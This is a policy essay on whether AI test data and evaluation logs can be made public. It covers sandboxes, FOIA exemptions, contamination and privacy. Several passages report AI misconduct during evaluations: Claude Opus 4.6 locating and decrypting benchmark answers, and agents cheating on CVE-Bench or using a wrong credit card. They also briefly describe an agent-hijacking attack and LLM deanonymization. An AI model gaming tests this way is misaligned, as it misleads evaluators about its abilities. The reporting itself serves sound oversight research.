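Utah's AI office can offer firms a more valuable concession by signing agreements that temporarily relax state rules. In January 2026, the state announced one with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. Under the announced terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone. The company reports to the AI office, which reports to state legislators every year.

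Utah publishes its agreements, which already makes it more open than CAISI. It could also publish how often doctors disagreed with the AI when they reviewed its first 250 prescription renewals, and why, without revealing anything about a patient. Those reviews would be much better evidence than the figure that attracted attention at the launch. Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but those cases involved a different task from renewing a blood-pressure prescription.

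In early 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which it had set up, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testers, and it did not relax any rules. That May, the organisers published a report with case studies naming the participants. They wanted to develop a market for AI testing, so the case studies concentrate on how the testers chose risks and designed tests. The case studies include less detail on how often the applications failed, and there was no general release of logs.

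Organisations in the pilot rarely had suitable test data, and testers often had to create their own. If the participants keep those datasets private, the next hospital or bank to test a similar application may have to pay for the same work again.

### The American sharing condition

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government proposed a much more open approach, recommending sandboxes where researchers and companies could quickly deploy and test AI tools while "committing to open sharing of data and results". Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would enable the sandboxes, with support from CAISI.

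None of the schemes in Europe, Utah or Singapore would meet that condition, and no federal sandbox seems to have put it into practice. A likely candidate is TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices that the FDA announced in December 2025. It lets selected manufacturers offer a device without the usual authorisation while they collect performance data and report them to the agency. As in the EU, the data go to a regulator, and a university would still have to ask the manufacturer or the FDA for them. Some American road-testing rules for driverless cars come closer, because regulators publish the crash reports, but those rules predate the plan.

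The plan is a policy document, so nobody has to follow the recommendation. It also leaves "data" and "results" undefined, so a firm could publish one average score and say it had shared its results. An agency that wanted the condition to work would have to specify whether firms must release item-level results, full logs or incident reports, and by what date.

### Two trials of the same assistant

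Ordinary purchases usually have no disclosure rule, but agencies sometimes publish evaluations voluntarily. Britain's Department for Business and Trade tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, from October to December 2024. It gave out 1,000 licences, and about 300 users agreed to let the department analyse their data.

The department published an evaluation in 2025. In observed tasks, staff with Copilot wrote summaries a little faster and better, but analysed Excel data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that Copilot had made people more productive. Roughly a fifth of survey respondents had noticed made-up information in Copilot's output.

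The Government Digital Service ran a larger trial of the same product that autumn, with 20,000 civil servants. It reported that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. The larger trial may have included more people whose jobs suited Copilot, or people may overestimate how much time an assistant saves them. Neither body appears to have released the individual responses, which would help outsiders decide between these explanations.

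The figure for invented information is even harder to interpret. A wrong date in a routine email and a false statistic in a minister's briefing would count equally, and the survey missed errors that nobody noticed. A safety researcher would want to see Copilot's replies. The department may have been able to get them, because Copilot stores prompts and replies in the customer's own Microsoft account. That puts it in a stronger position than the city housing office, whose supplier holds the logs. But the conversations contain government business and personal details, so the department would have had to plan for their release before the trial started.

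### ShotSpotter and the missing sounds

The American company ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, shows what can happen when a city accepts the supplier's terms. The company puts microphones around a neighbourhood and uses software to locate loud bangs and judge whether they were probably gunshots. Its reviewers then listen to the recordings and decide whether to alert the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract with the company in 2018.

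ShotSpotter's standard contract made the data the company's property and gave the police a licence to use them. Under *Feist*, no one can own the fact that someone fired a gun, but the company held the recordings, and its customers had agreed to limits on how they could use the data they received. A model clause that kept the rights with the public body could have prevented this.

The company advertised an accuracy rate of 97%. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy it had hired, calculated the rate from the company's records for 2019 and 2020. The calculation relied on police departments to report mistakes, so if officers found an empty street and didn't contact the company, the alert counted as correct. Officers with another call waiting had little reason to file a report.

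City oversight offices used records that the cities controlled and got very different numbers. Chicago's inspector general looked at 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them (9%). New York City's comptroller found that police had confirmed shootings in 122 of the 940 alerts they answered in June 2023 (13%).

A real gunshot can leave nothing for police to find, for example if someone fires into the air and leaves before officers arrive, or if the shell casing rolls into a drain. These low figures therefore do not show that about 90% of the alerts were false. The city records show what officers found and the company's figure shows how often customers complained, so neither measures how well the system distinguishes gunshots from fireworks.

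To measure that, a researcher would need a large sample of recordings, including sounds the company had rejected, and independent evidence of what caused them. The police received alerts and short audio clips, but not all the rejected sounds, so an outsider couldn't calculate how many real gunshots the reviewers had dismissed as fireworks. Controlled tests with live gunfire would help, but they cover a few locations on a few days, and a city would have to organise them with the company's cooperation.

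The uncertainty also affected research on gun violence. In 2016, the economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac used ShotSpotter data from Washington and Oakland to estimate that only about 12% of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call reporting shots. The researchers couldn't check the alerts against the company's full recordings. If many of the alerts were really fireworks, the study overstated how much gunfire goes unreported.

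## Which reasons for withholding test data hold up?

ShotSpotter's contracts kept its recordings from outsiders whether or not the company had a good reason for secrecy. Developers and agencies could give five reasons for withholding AI test data: rivals might learn from it, attackers might use it, future models might train on the questions, users might lose their privacy, and developers might stop volunteering for tests. Privacy and security sometimes justify keeping data secret permanently. The other three reasons usually justify only delaying release or redacting parts of the data.

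### What could a rival learn?

Developers have a strong case for secrecy when they give testers access that no customer gets. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor users. A rival with this material could copy much of the system without paying for the research.

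Few test records reveal that much. The table sorts them by what a competitor could learn.

| Data | What a rival could learn | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Results for an unreleased model | What the developer's next product can do | Until release |
| Dates and number of test runs | When a release is near, and how many versions exist | Until release |
| Safeguard design | How to build a similar filter | Until the developer replaces it, which may take years |
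| Hidden instructions, which the developer adds before the user's message | How the developer steers its product | Until the developer rewrites them |
| Reasoning text | How the model works through problems, and material for training another model | Possibly for years |
| Failure rate on a known task | That the product often fails at it | Hardly at all, once the model is on sale |

A list of test runs can reveal a company's release plans. Chatbot Arena is a website where the public compares answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4. A competitor would have wanted that information before the launch, but it was worth little afterward.

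A failure rate is the hardest item to defend as a commercial secret, because outsiders can usually measure it once the product is on sale. A bad result might reduce the developer's sales, but only because customers would know more about what they were buying. OpenAI disclosed that an attack CAISI devised against its ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it evidently thought it could publish that figure safely.

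Redacting reasoning text makes it harder for researchers to work out whether an agent misunderstood its task or knowingly broke a rule. An agency could publish the agent's actions and let approved researchers read the reasoning.

Secrecy can also harm competition. The White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its August briefings on the testing framework. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that more than 25 organisations, from both left and right, asked for the framework to be published. They argued that the largest laboratories could prepare for the review while everyone else had to guess.

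### Can a warning help an attacker?

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent shows that a security finding can be published without the details that would make it dangerous. In July 2025, CAISI found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with agent hijacking, which works through hidden instructions. The combination could have let someone control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. OpenAI's public account in September gave the consequences and success rate of the attack but left out the steps.

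Even a bare warning can tell attackers where to look before a flaw is repaired, which is a good reason to delay publication until then. But a repair doesn't always make the details harmless. In its work on agent hijacking, NIST advises evaluators to keep adapting their attacks, because systems that resist known attacks may still be open to others. An attacker could also vary the published method. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies people have already downloaded, so waiting achieves much less. Instructions for making a weapon need to stay secret indefinitely, because no software update makes them safe.

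None of this justifies hiding that a model is dangerous. A hospital can act on UK AISI's Zero Energy report without knowing which commands the models typed. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the June instruction to CAISI, which seems to have ignored this distinction between a finding and the details of the test. The Next Web makes a similar point about the August framework. The government could say who conducts the review, and on what timetable, without revealing any test.

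Logs can also contain passwords and access keys. *Soei* (2026), a paper on recording the work of AI coding agents, examined 45 sessions from one developer and found text that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were prompts typed by a person. The agents had repeated the secrets in their own messages and commands, so an agency that checked only what its staff typed would miss nearly all of these records. Some matches may have been false alarms, but 208 were high-confidence. Redaction works well here because keys have recognisable formats. When the researchers filtered the same records before storing them, no matches remained.

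### Does publishing a test spoil it?

Training on test questions can raise a model's score a great deal. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two versions of a small open-weight model. The version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5% across six tests. The version trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of the tests averaged 53.3%. The second version scored 40% on one mathematics competition, compared with 21.7% for the first, but the two scored the same on another.

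Something similar has happened outside the laboratory with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, drawn from public code, that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, for some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem. Google's model needed only a task's identification number to do this. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

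An AI agent can also look up the answers during a test. The Decoder describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the password for the encrypted answers in public code, and decrypted all 1,266. The effect on scores was small in this case. Anthropic lowered the model's best result from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those 11 problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved eight.

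These examples support keeping current questions secret, but secrecy doesn't solve the whole problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five ways in which a model can get improper help:

- It trained on the question itself.
- It trained on the material from which someone wrote the question.
- It trained on later news that gives away the answer.
- It trained on so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern.
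- It finds the answer during the test.

Withholding a test keeps its questions out of a model's training data, but not the published material they are based on. A private genomics test based on published case reports, for example, may cover only material the model was trained on. This could affect NIST's AITE testbed, because genomics is one of its first subjects, according to Bordoloi (2026). To avoid the problem, both the questions and the data behind them would have to be unpublished.

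Secrecy also makes it harder to find bad questions. OpenAI checked 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Anyone could have made these checks, because the questions were public. If a government test is secret, outsiders have to trust that the agency looked for such faults.

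The logs can reveal faults in the test as well as in the model. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports what CAISI staff found when they searched old transcripts with an AI tool. In at least 4.8% of logs from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, the model succeeded by cheating. It crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On another test, Cybench, the model succeeded by looking up answers in 0.3% of logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which covers 21,730 agent runs, describes agents that looked up answers online and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card.

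An agency can get most of these benefits by delaying publication. It could use a set of questions for a year, then retire the set and publish it with the answers and logs. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents with 68 held-out scenarios, recommends delaying or rotating scenarios and retiring any that leak. The agency can also publish a sample immediately. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which keeps the rest secret.

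Retiring questions works only if the new ones differ from the old ones. On Chatbot Arena, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. An agency would therefore have to pay for new questions, and OpenAI warns that writing them privately takes a lot of resources. A longer delay before release may be reasonable for a simulated company network that took months to build, but it is harder to accept for eight prompts about meal planning.

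### Can an agency remove the person from a conversation?

Deleting names often doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because the rest of the text can identify the speaker. A tenant might mention being a night-shift nurse, having twins and living above a bakery. Many people fit each of these details, but perhaps only one fits all three. Finding that person used to take a patient investigator, but an AI agent with web search can now attempt it for little money.

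In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people used AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of those 24 to particular publications, some of them dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried 33 of the scientists' interviews and believe they identified nine people, though they could not fully verify the matches.

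Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they could check every guess. The best models named the right person in just under half. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had solved, and at least one model still solved 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with false ones halved the average accuracy but would also leave researchers with false data.

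Writing style can identify people too. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) matched anonymous conversations to other conversations by the same users. It identified 50–75% of about 30 users of a coding assistant in at least one conversation, but at most 10% of users in a larger collection of general chats. Rewriting the text before matching made almost no difference. An attacker would need other samples of each person's writing, which an AI company with millions of account holders may well have.

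The risk for an average tenant is probably lower than in these results, because the people in Wen and Li's artificial interviews had discussed their lives publicly on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. But a 3.4% rate across 10,000 tenants' conversations would still expose 340 people, and a landlord or former partner may know things about a tenant that a search engine can't find. The risk also grows as models improve, and the city cannot take back a published transcript.

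Consent justifies releasing volunteers' data better than redaction does. When Li complained, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The release may be acceptable if the participants understood how easily someone could identify them. Consent is a weaker justification when the data comes from a tenant who needs urgent advice, because the tenant isn't really free to refuse.

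Privacy therefore justifies lasting secrecy for most raw conversations from a pilot, but not for scripted tests or the number and types of failures. An agency could also write new questions that trigger the same fault without using any tenant's details. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that anonymisation and gated access for independent evaluators can together answer the objections about privacy, trade secrets and contamination. Given the re-identification experiments, gated access would have to provide most of the protection.

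### Would developers stop taking part?

The threat to stop volunteering is credible for unreleased models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give UK AISI access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. About two months earlier, the institute had run the evaluation in which agents attacked real people, so the companies may have disliked the attention. They may also have had other reasons, such as security or a tight release schedule.

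UK AISI's December report on two new OpenAI models suggests that OpenAI's refusal, if it happened, was temporary or partial. The episode shows that access is fragile, but it isn't good evidence that publication makes developers withdraw it.

Developers also benefit from these tests. OpenAI says that UK AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and that the work led to fixes in its products. A company that withdraws loses this expert testing and would have to arrange its own. NIST's face recognition tests remain the best evidence that publishing named results need not drive developers away.

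Agencies sometimes keep developers happy by letting them hide bad results, and this can be worse than losing a few participants. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. If a company tests ten equally good versions, luck will put one on top, so the published score will tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result permanently and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time. A short delay before publication would be a safer concession, because it lets a developer repair a fault but not choose which results the public sees.

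The argument is weaker for a pilot, because a city paying for a chatbot can choose another supplier if the first refuses to report its failures, unless every supplier refuses.

### May a developer train on the logs?

It would be odd to find a fault at public expense and then forbid the developer to use the evidence to fix it. OpenAI used some of UK AISI's findings to train its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. It also tested its monitoring system against the general-purpose attacks the institute had discovered. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

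However, training on logs can also teach a model to do well on a particular test. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. The model's win rate against a rival on questions typical of the site rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. An AI judge decided the comparisons, so the exact win rates need some caution, but the model had apparently become better at Arena-style questions without becoming more capable in general.

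A developer's score after such training is therefore poor evidence that it has fixed the fault. Suppose a housing chatbot gives dangerous eviction advice in 40 of 1,000 tests, and the developer trains it on those 40 transcripts. The chatbot may then answer all 40 correctly but still fail when a tenant describes the same problem differently. The agency needs new questions to test whether the fault remains.

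Keeping test questions from the developer can be difficult, because in a test like NIST's ARIA the developer can record every question as it arrives. NIST doesn't allow the chatbot to adapt from one user's session to the next, but that rule doesn't cover later training on the recordings. Once a question reaches a developer's servers, it is secret only from that developer's rivals, so the agency should treat it as used.

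Whoever holds the logs also gains an advantage by training on them. On Chatbot Arena, companies that host their own models can collect every question sent to them, while others may have to ask for a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models combined. A public pilot could have the same effect. If only the housing chatbot's supplier can learn from six months of tenants' questions, it will have an advantage over every competitor when the city buys a permanent system.

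The fairest arrangement is probably to let the tested developer use the logs for repairs, and to give competitors the same logs once the agency has stopped using the test questions and removed private information. Where the agency can't share real conversations, it could give every bidder the same artificial examples of the faults. The tested developer would still be ahead for a while, but that seems acceptable for the sake of fixing dangerous advice quickly.

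### How long should each kind of data stay secret?

In the table, "none" means the reason doesn't support withholding. "Delay" means waiting until the developer releases the model or repairs the fault, or until the agency retires the question. If several reasons cover the same material, the strictest entry should apply.

| Layer | Competition | Security | Spoiled tests | Privacy | Participation |
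|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | None | Redact dangerous content | Delay | None if scripted; otherwise rewrite | None |
| Model outputs | Delay for unreleased models | Redact; lasting secrecy for weapon instructions | Delay | None if scripted; otherwise summarise | Short delay |
| Evaluation logs | Redact safeguard design, hidden instructions and reasoning text | Redact keys and attack steps | Delay, but publish a sample now | None if scripted; lasting secrecy for most real users' conversations | Short delay |
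| Human judgements | None | Redact dangerous details | Delay if they reveal answers | Summarise | None |
| Scores | Delay for unreleased models | Delay if they point to an unrepaired flaw | None | None, except for very small groups | Short delay |
| Incident reports | Redact design details | Delay, then redact attack steps | Redact live questions | Summarise | Short delay |
| Operating records | Summarise | Lasting secrecy for keys that still work; summarise the rest | None | Summarise | Summarise |
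| Personal data | None | Lasting secrecy | None | Lasting secrecy without informed consent | Lasting secrecy, if users would otherwise stay away |

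## Can outsiders force the release of test data?

Anyone who thinks an agency is wrongly withholding test data can request it under a public-records law. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies, which normally have 20 working days to answer. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue. The court then reviews the refusal afresh, and the agency has to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains.

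A request for AI test data succeeds only if the agency has the data and no exemption covers them. The agency probably won't have most of the useful data from pilots, and an exemption will probably cover most data from tests of unreleased models.

### Does the agency have the data?

The main authority is *Forsham v. Harris*, a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Between 1961 and 1978, the government spent about $15 million on a study of diabetes treatments at 12 clinics. The study generated more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients, and its results suggested that the drug tolbutamide raised the risk of death from heart disease. The FDA relied on the study when it proposed warning labels. A group of diabetes doctors who doubted the findings asked the researchers for the raw data and then requested it from the government under FOIA, but both refused.

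The doctors lost in court. The government had a right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of them, but it had used neither right. The Court held that FOIA covers records an agency has created or obtained, not records that "merely could have been obtained". FDA auditors had copied a small sample of the data, and the government released that sample. A contractor had looked at some of the raw data for the government, but it handed over only a report, so its access didn't help the doctors.

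The same rule would apply to the federal housing agency whose vendor holds the logs of the chatbot's eviction advice. If the agency orders delivery of 200 logs, a tenants' group can request those 200. But the group probably has nothing to request if an evaluator reads the logs at the vendor's office and takes no copy. An agency that expects embarrassing requests therefore has a reason not to ask for delivery.

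Courts have relaxed the rule slightly. In 1996, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, treated data tapes held by a contractor as agency records because the health department had closely controlled the contractor's work on them. The contractor that received ARIA's raw conversations for NIST appears to be in a similar position, but a company selling an ordinary chatbot subscription does not.

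Congress eventually responded to *Forsham* too, with a 1998 spending law that told the White House budget office to open data from federal grants to FOIA requests. The office issued a narrow rule in 1999 that requires the agency that awarded a grant to get data from the grantee when someone requests it, but only if the data is behind published findings that the government used in developing an action with the force of law. The rule excludes trade secrets and commercial information, and it doesn't cover procurement contracts.

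This rule will seldom apply to AI test data. For example, if a university uses a grant to test chatbots, the rule doesn't apply when NIST cites the results in voluntary guidance, because the guidance isn't binding. But the university may have to hand over its transcripts if a regulator cites the results in a binding safety rule.

Pilots raise a further problem because some conversations with AI may never become official records. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight. In a lawsuit described in Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026), the news organisation The War Horse is seeking records of how senior military officials use generative AI.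 The case may test what records requesters can obtain.

FOIA also doesn't require an agency to analyse anything. A researcher can ask NIST for existing transcripts or tables of failures, but can't make NIST calculate a failure rate.

### Which exemptions matter?

FOIA has nine exemptions, and five are likely to come up in requests for AI test data. Exemption 1 covers properly classified material. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, such as the CRADA statute, which can protect joint results for up to five years. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice, and Exemption 6 covers personal privacy. An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so it can't withhold all 1,000 scripted transcripts just because ten contain exempt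 information.

None of these exemptions clearly fits a held-out test that the agency wrote itself. If an outside company supplied the questions in confidence, Exemption 4 would probably cover them. Otherwise the agency would need another legal reason to withhold the test, such as classification.

Exemption 4 is the hardest for researchers to overcome, because of a lawsuit over food-stamp data. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store had taken in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. At the time, many courts allowed agencies to withhold business information only if its release was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm". After a trial, the district court found that releasing the figures might cause some harm, but not enough to meet that standard, and ordered the department to release them.

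In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Gorsuch rejected that test because it appears nowhere in the statute. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would also have required some harm to the company.

The change gives developers an easier argument for withholding safety data. Under the old test, a developer would have struggled to show that releasing the failure rate of a chatbot already on sale would cause substantial competitive harm. Now it can start by showing that it never publishes such figures.

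#### The harm test of 2016

Since 2016, Congress has also allowed agencies to withhold exempt information only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if a law forbids release. The Argus Leader's request predated this rule, so the Supreme Court didn't apply it.

Lower courts have since disagreed about how to combine the two. In 2019, a federal judge in California held that Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself. On that reading, any release causes the harm, and the 2016 test adds nothing. Soon afterwards, a judge in Washington, DC, required an explanation of how releasing the particular information would hurt the company's business. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York also looked for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, but it let the FDA withhold parts of the trial reports on a drug for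 Duchenne muscular dystrophy because the manufacturer had shown how rivals could benefit from them.

Under the Washington and New York reading, a safety researcher has a reasonable argument, because the housing chatbot's vendor would have to explain what it would lose if the public could read the chatbot's wrong advice about eviction. It is less clear whether sales lost through bad publicity would count as harm. They generally didn't under the old test, which required the harm to come from competitors using the information, but "commercial interests" could be broader.

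#### Why a promise of secrecy matters

Gorsuch left open whether information can lose its protection if a company gives it to the government without any assurance of privacy. The Court didn't need to decide because the shops had such an assurance. A requester can therefore still argue that a developer without one has no claim to confidentiality, but not if the testing agreement provides it.

Information that a company gives the government voluntarily can be hard for outsiders to obtain. The nuclear industry's safety institute had voluntarily given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission confidential reports on events at power plants. A campaign group requested them, but in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington let the commission withhold them because the institute didn't customarily release such reports. Frontier-model testing is also voluntary, so developers could make much the same argument.

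But a promise alone isn't enough, because Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", which excludes what the government produces itself. In 2010, the appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans, partly because the Fed had made the loans itself and so hadn't obtained that information from the banks. By the same reasoning, a score that CAISI calculates isn't obtained from OpenAI. A developer could reply that a transcript reveals how its unreleased model works. The appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let the aviation regulator withhold its own comments on Boeing's repairs to the 737 MAX because they would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. The court found that officials' public promises of transparency didn't cancel Boeing's expectation of privacy.

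The legal form of CAISI's agreements also affects which exemptions are available. A CRADA is governed by a statute that allows an Exemption 3 claim. A memorandum of understanding can't create an Exemption 3 claim, but it can provide the assurance of privacy that helps under Exemption 4.

The table applies these rules to five possible requests. The last column is a judgement, since no court seems to have ruled on any of them.

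| Request | Does the agency have it? | Main obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's scripted dialogues | Yes, or its contractor does | Few; developers agreed that the replies were not proprietary | Good |
| Item-level results for GLM-5.2 | Yes; CAISI ran the tests on its own servers | Dangerous details and questions still in use | Fair |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Yes | Terms that the developers call confidential | Fair, at least in part |
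| Transcripts from an unreleased American model | Probably | A promise of secrecy, or classification | Poor |
| Failure logs that a pilot's supplier never delivered | No | *Forsham* | Very poor |

The ARIA agreement lets NIST decide whether to publish the dialogues, but if anyone requests them under FOIA, NIST must release them unless an exemption applies.

Even where an exemption applies, an agency may sometimes choose to release the data. According to the Department of Justice, the Supreme Court held in 1979 that exemptions are discretionary. Agencies have little discretion over business information, however, because a separate criminal statute forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Department also notes that companies can sue to stop a release. They can do this in state courts too, as Waymo did over California's records on its driverless cars.

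### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The first serious test of these rules for frontier AI concerns the testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, wants the framework, not test results.

Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to four agencies on 7 August: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The request covered the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate on security flaws.

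The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The other three hadn't addressed the substance of the request when Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, according to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The group asked the court to order a response by 30 September, arguing that each new model release made the information less useful.

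The science office then released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that nearly everything of interest was redacted. The pages did show, unsurprisingly, that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September, the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the government later declined to produce the key documents.

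On 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the withheld records.

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | 1 (classified), 3 (statute) and 5 (internal) |
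| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 (business) |

The government's case for withholding the framework has several weaknesses. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The letter still invokes Exemption 1 and warns of grave damage to national security. This contradiction doesn't settle the matter, because officials have long been able to classify a document after someone requests it, but a judge may want to know when and why the framework's status changed.

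Exemption 5 also fits poorly. The privilege for deliberations normally covers what officials write before they decide, and the framework appears to be final. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But the complaint says the government shared the framework with selected AI companies, and a document that companies have received no longer seems internal. This argument against the exemption would be weaker if the companies had only heard a briefing.

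The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A rulebook the government wrote for companies doesn't look like that kind of information, though parts of it might reveal some.

The government has a better case for withholding the emails about trusted partners. It says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and Gorsuch quotes a congressional report that used customer lists as an example of what Exemption 4 protects. The government could still try to release the dates or the names of the models.

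Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November, and none seems to have appeared since. A judge can read the withheld records in private before deciding.

Even if the lawsuit fully succeeded, it would not produce any evaluation logs, because the complaint explicitly excludes the classified benchmarks. But the framework might show who keeps the test results and whether a developer can block their release, although at seven pages it has little room for detail.

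The index itself shows that the emails clearing trusted partners began on 25 June, about five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who got early access before they had finished the rules. The index lists no document described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Either the government doesn't have one, or its search didn't find it.

### Britain and the European Union

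British law makes the first step easier for requesters because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf. If a British council's contract requires the chatbot supplier to keep failure logs for the council, a tenant can request them even if the council has no copy. The supplier might still argue that it holds the logs only for its own purposes, so the contract's wording matters.

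The Act has two main exemptions for business information. Under section 43, an authority may withhold trade secrets, or information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. Evidence that a product gives dangerous advice would weigh heavily in favour of release. Section 41 covers information the authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. It has no separate public-interest test, although a court can consider the public interest when deciding whether there was a breach.

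A promise of secrecy therefore matters in Britain too, but it doesn't cover everything. In 2006, a tribunal held that an airport's contract with Ryanair was not information "obtained" from the airline, because the two sides had agreed it together. On that reasoning, section 41 wouldn't protect UK AISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and to withhold them the government would have to rely on other exemptions, such as commercial interests or national security. Test results that the institute produced itself may also fall outside section 41. However, anything that came from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is completely exempt, which could shield much of the institute's cybersecurity work.

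The EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, covers documents that EU institutions hold, including those they receive from companies. National authorities follow their own countries' access laws instead. A request to the Commission for a sandbox exit report will normally fail because the Commission can see the report only if the firm agrees.

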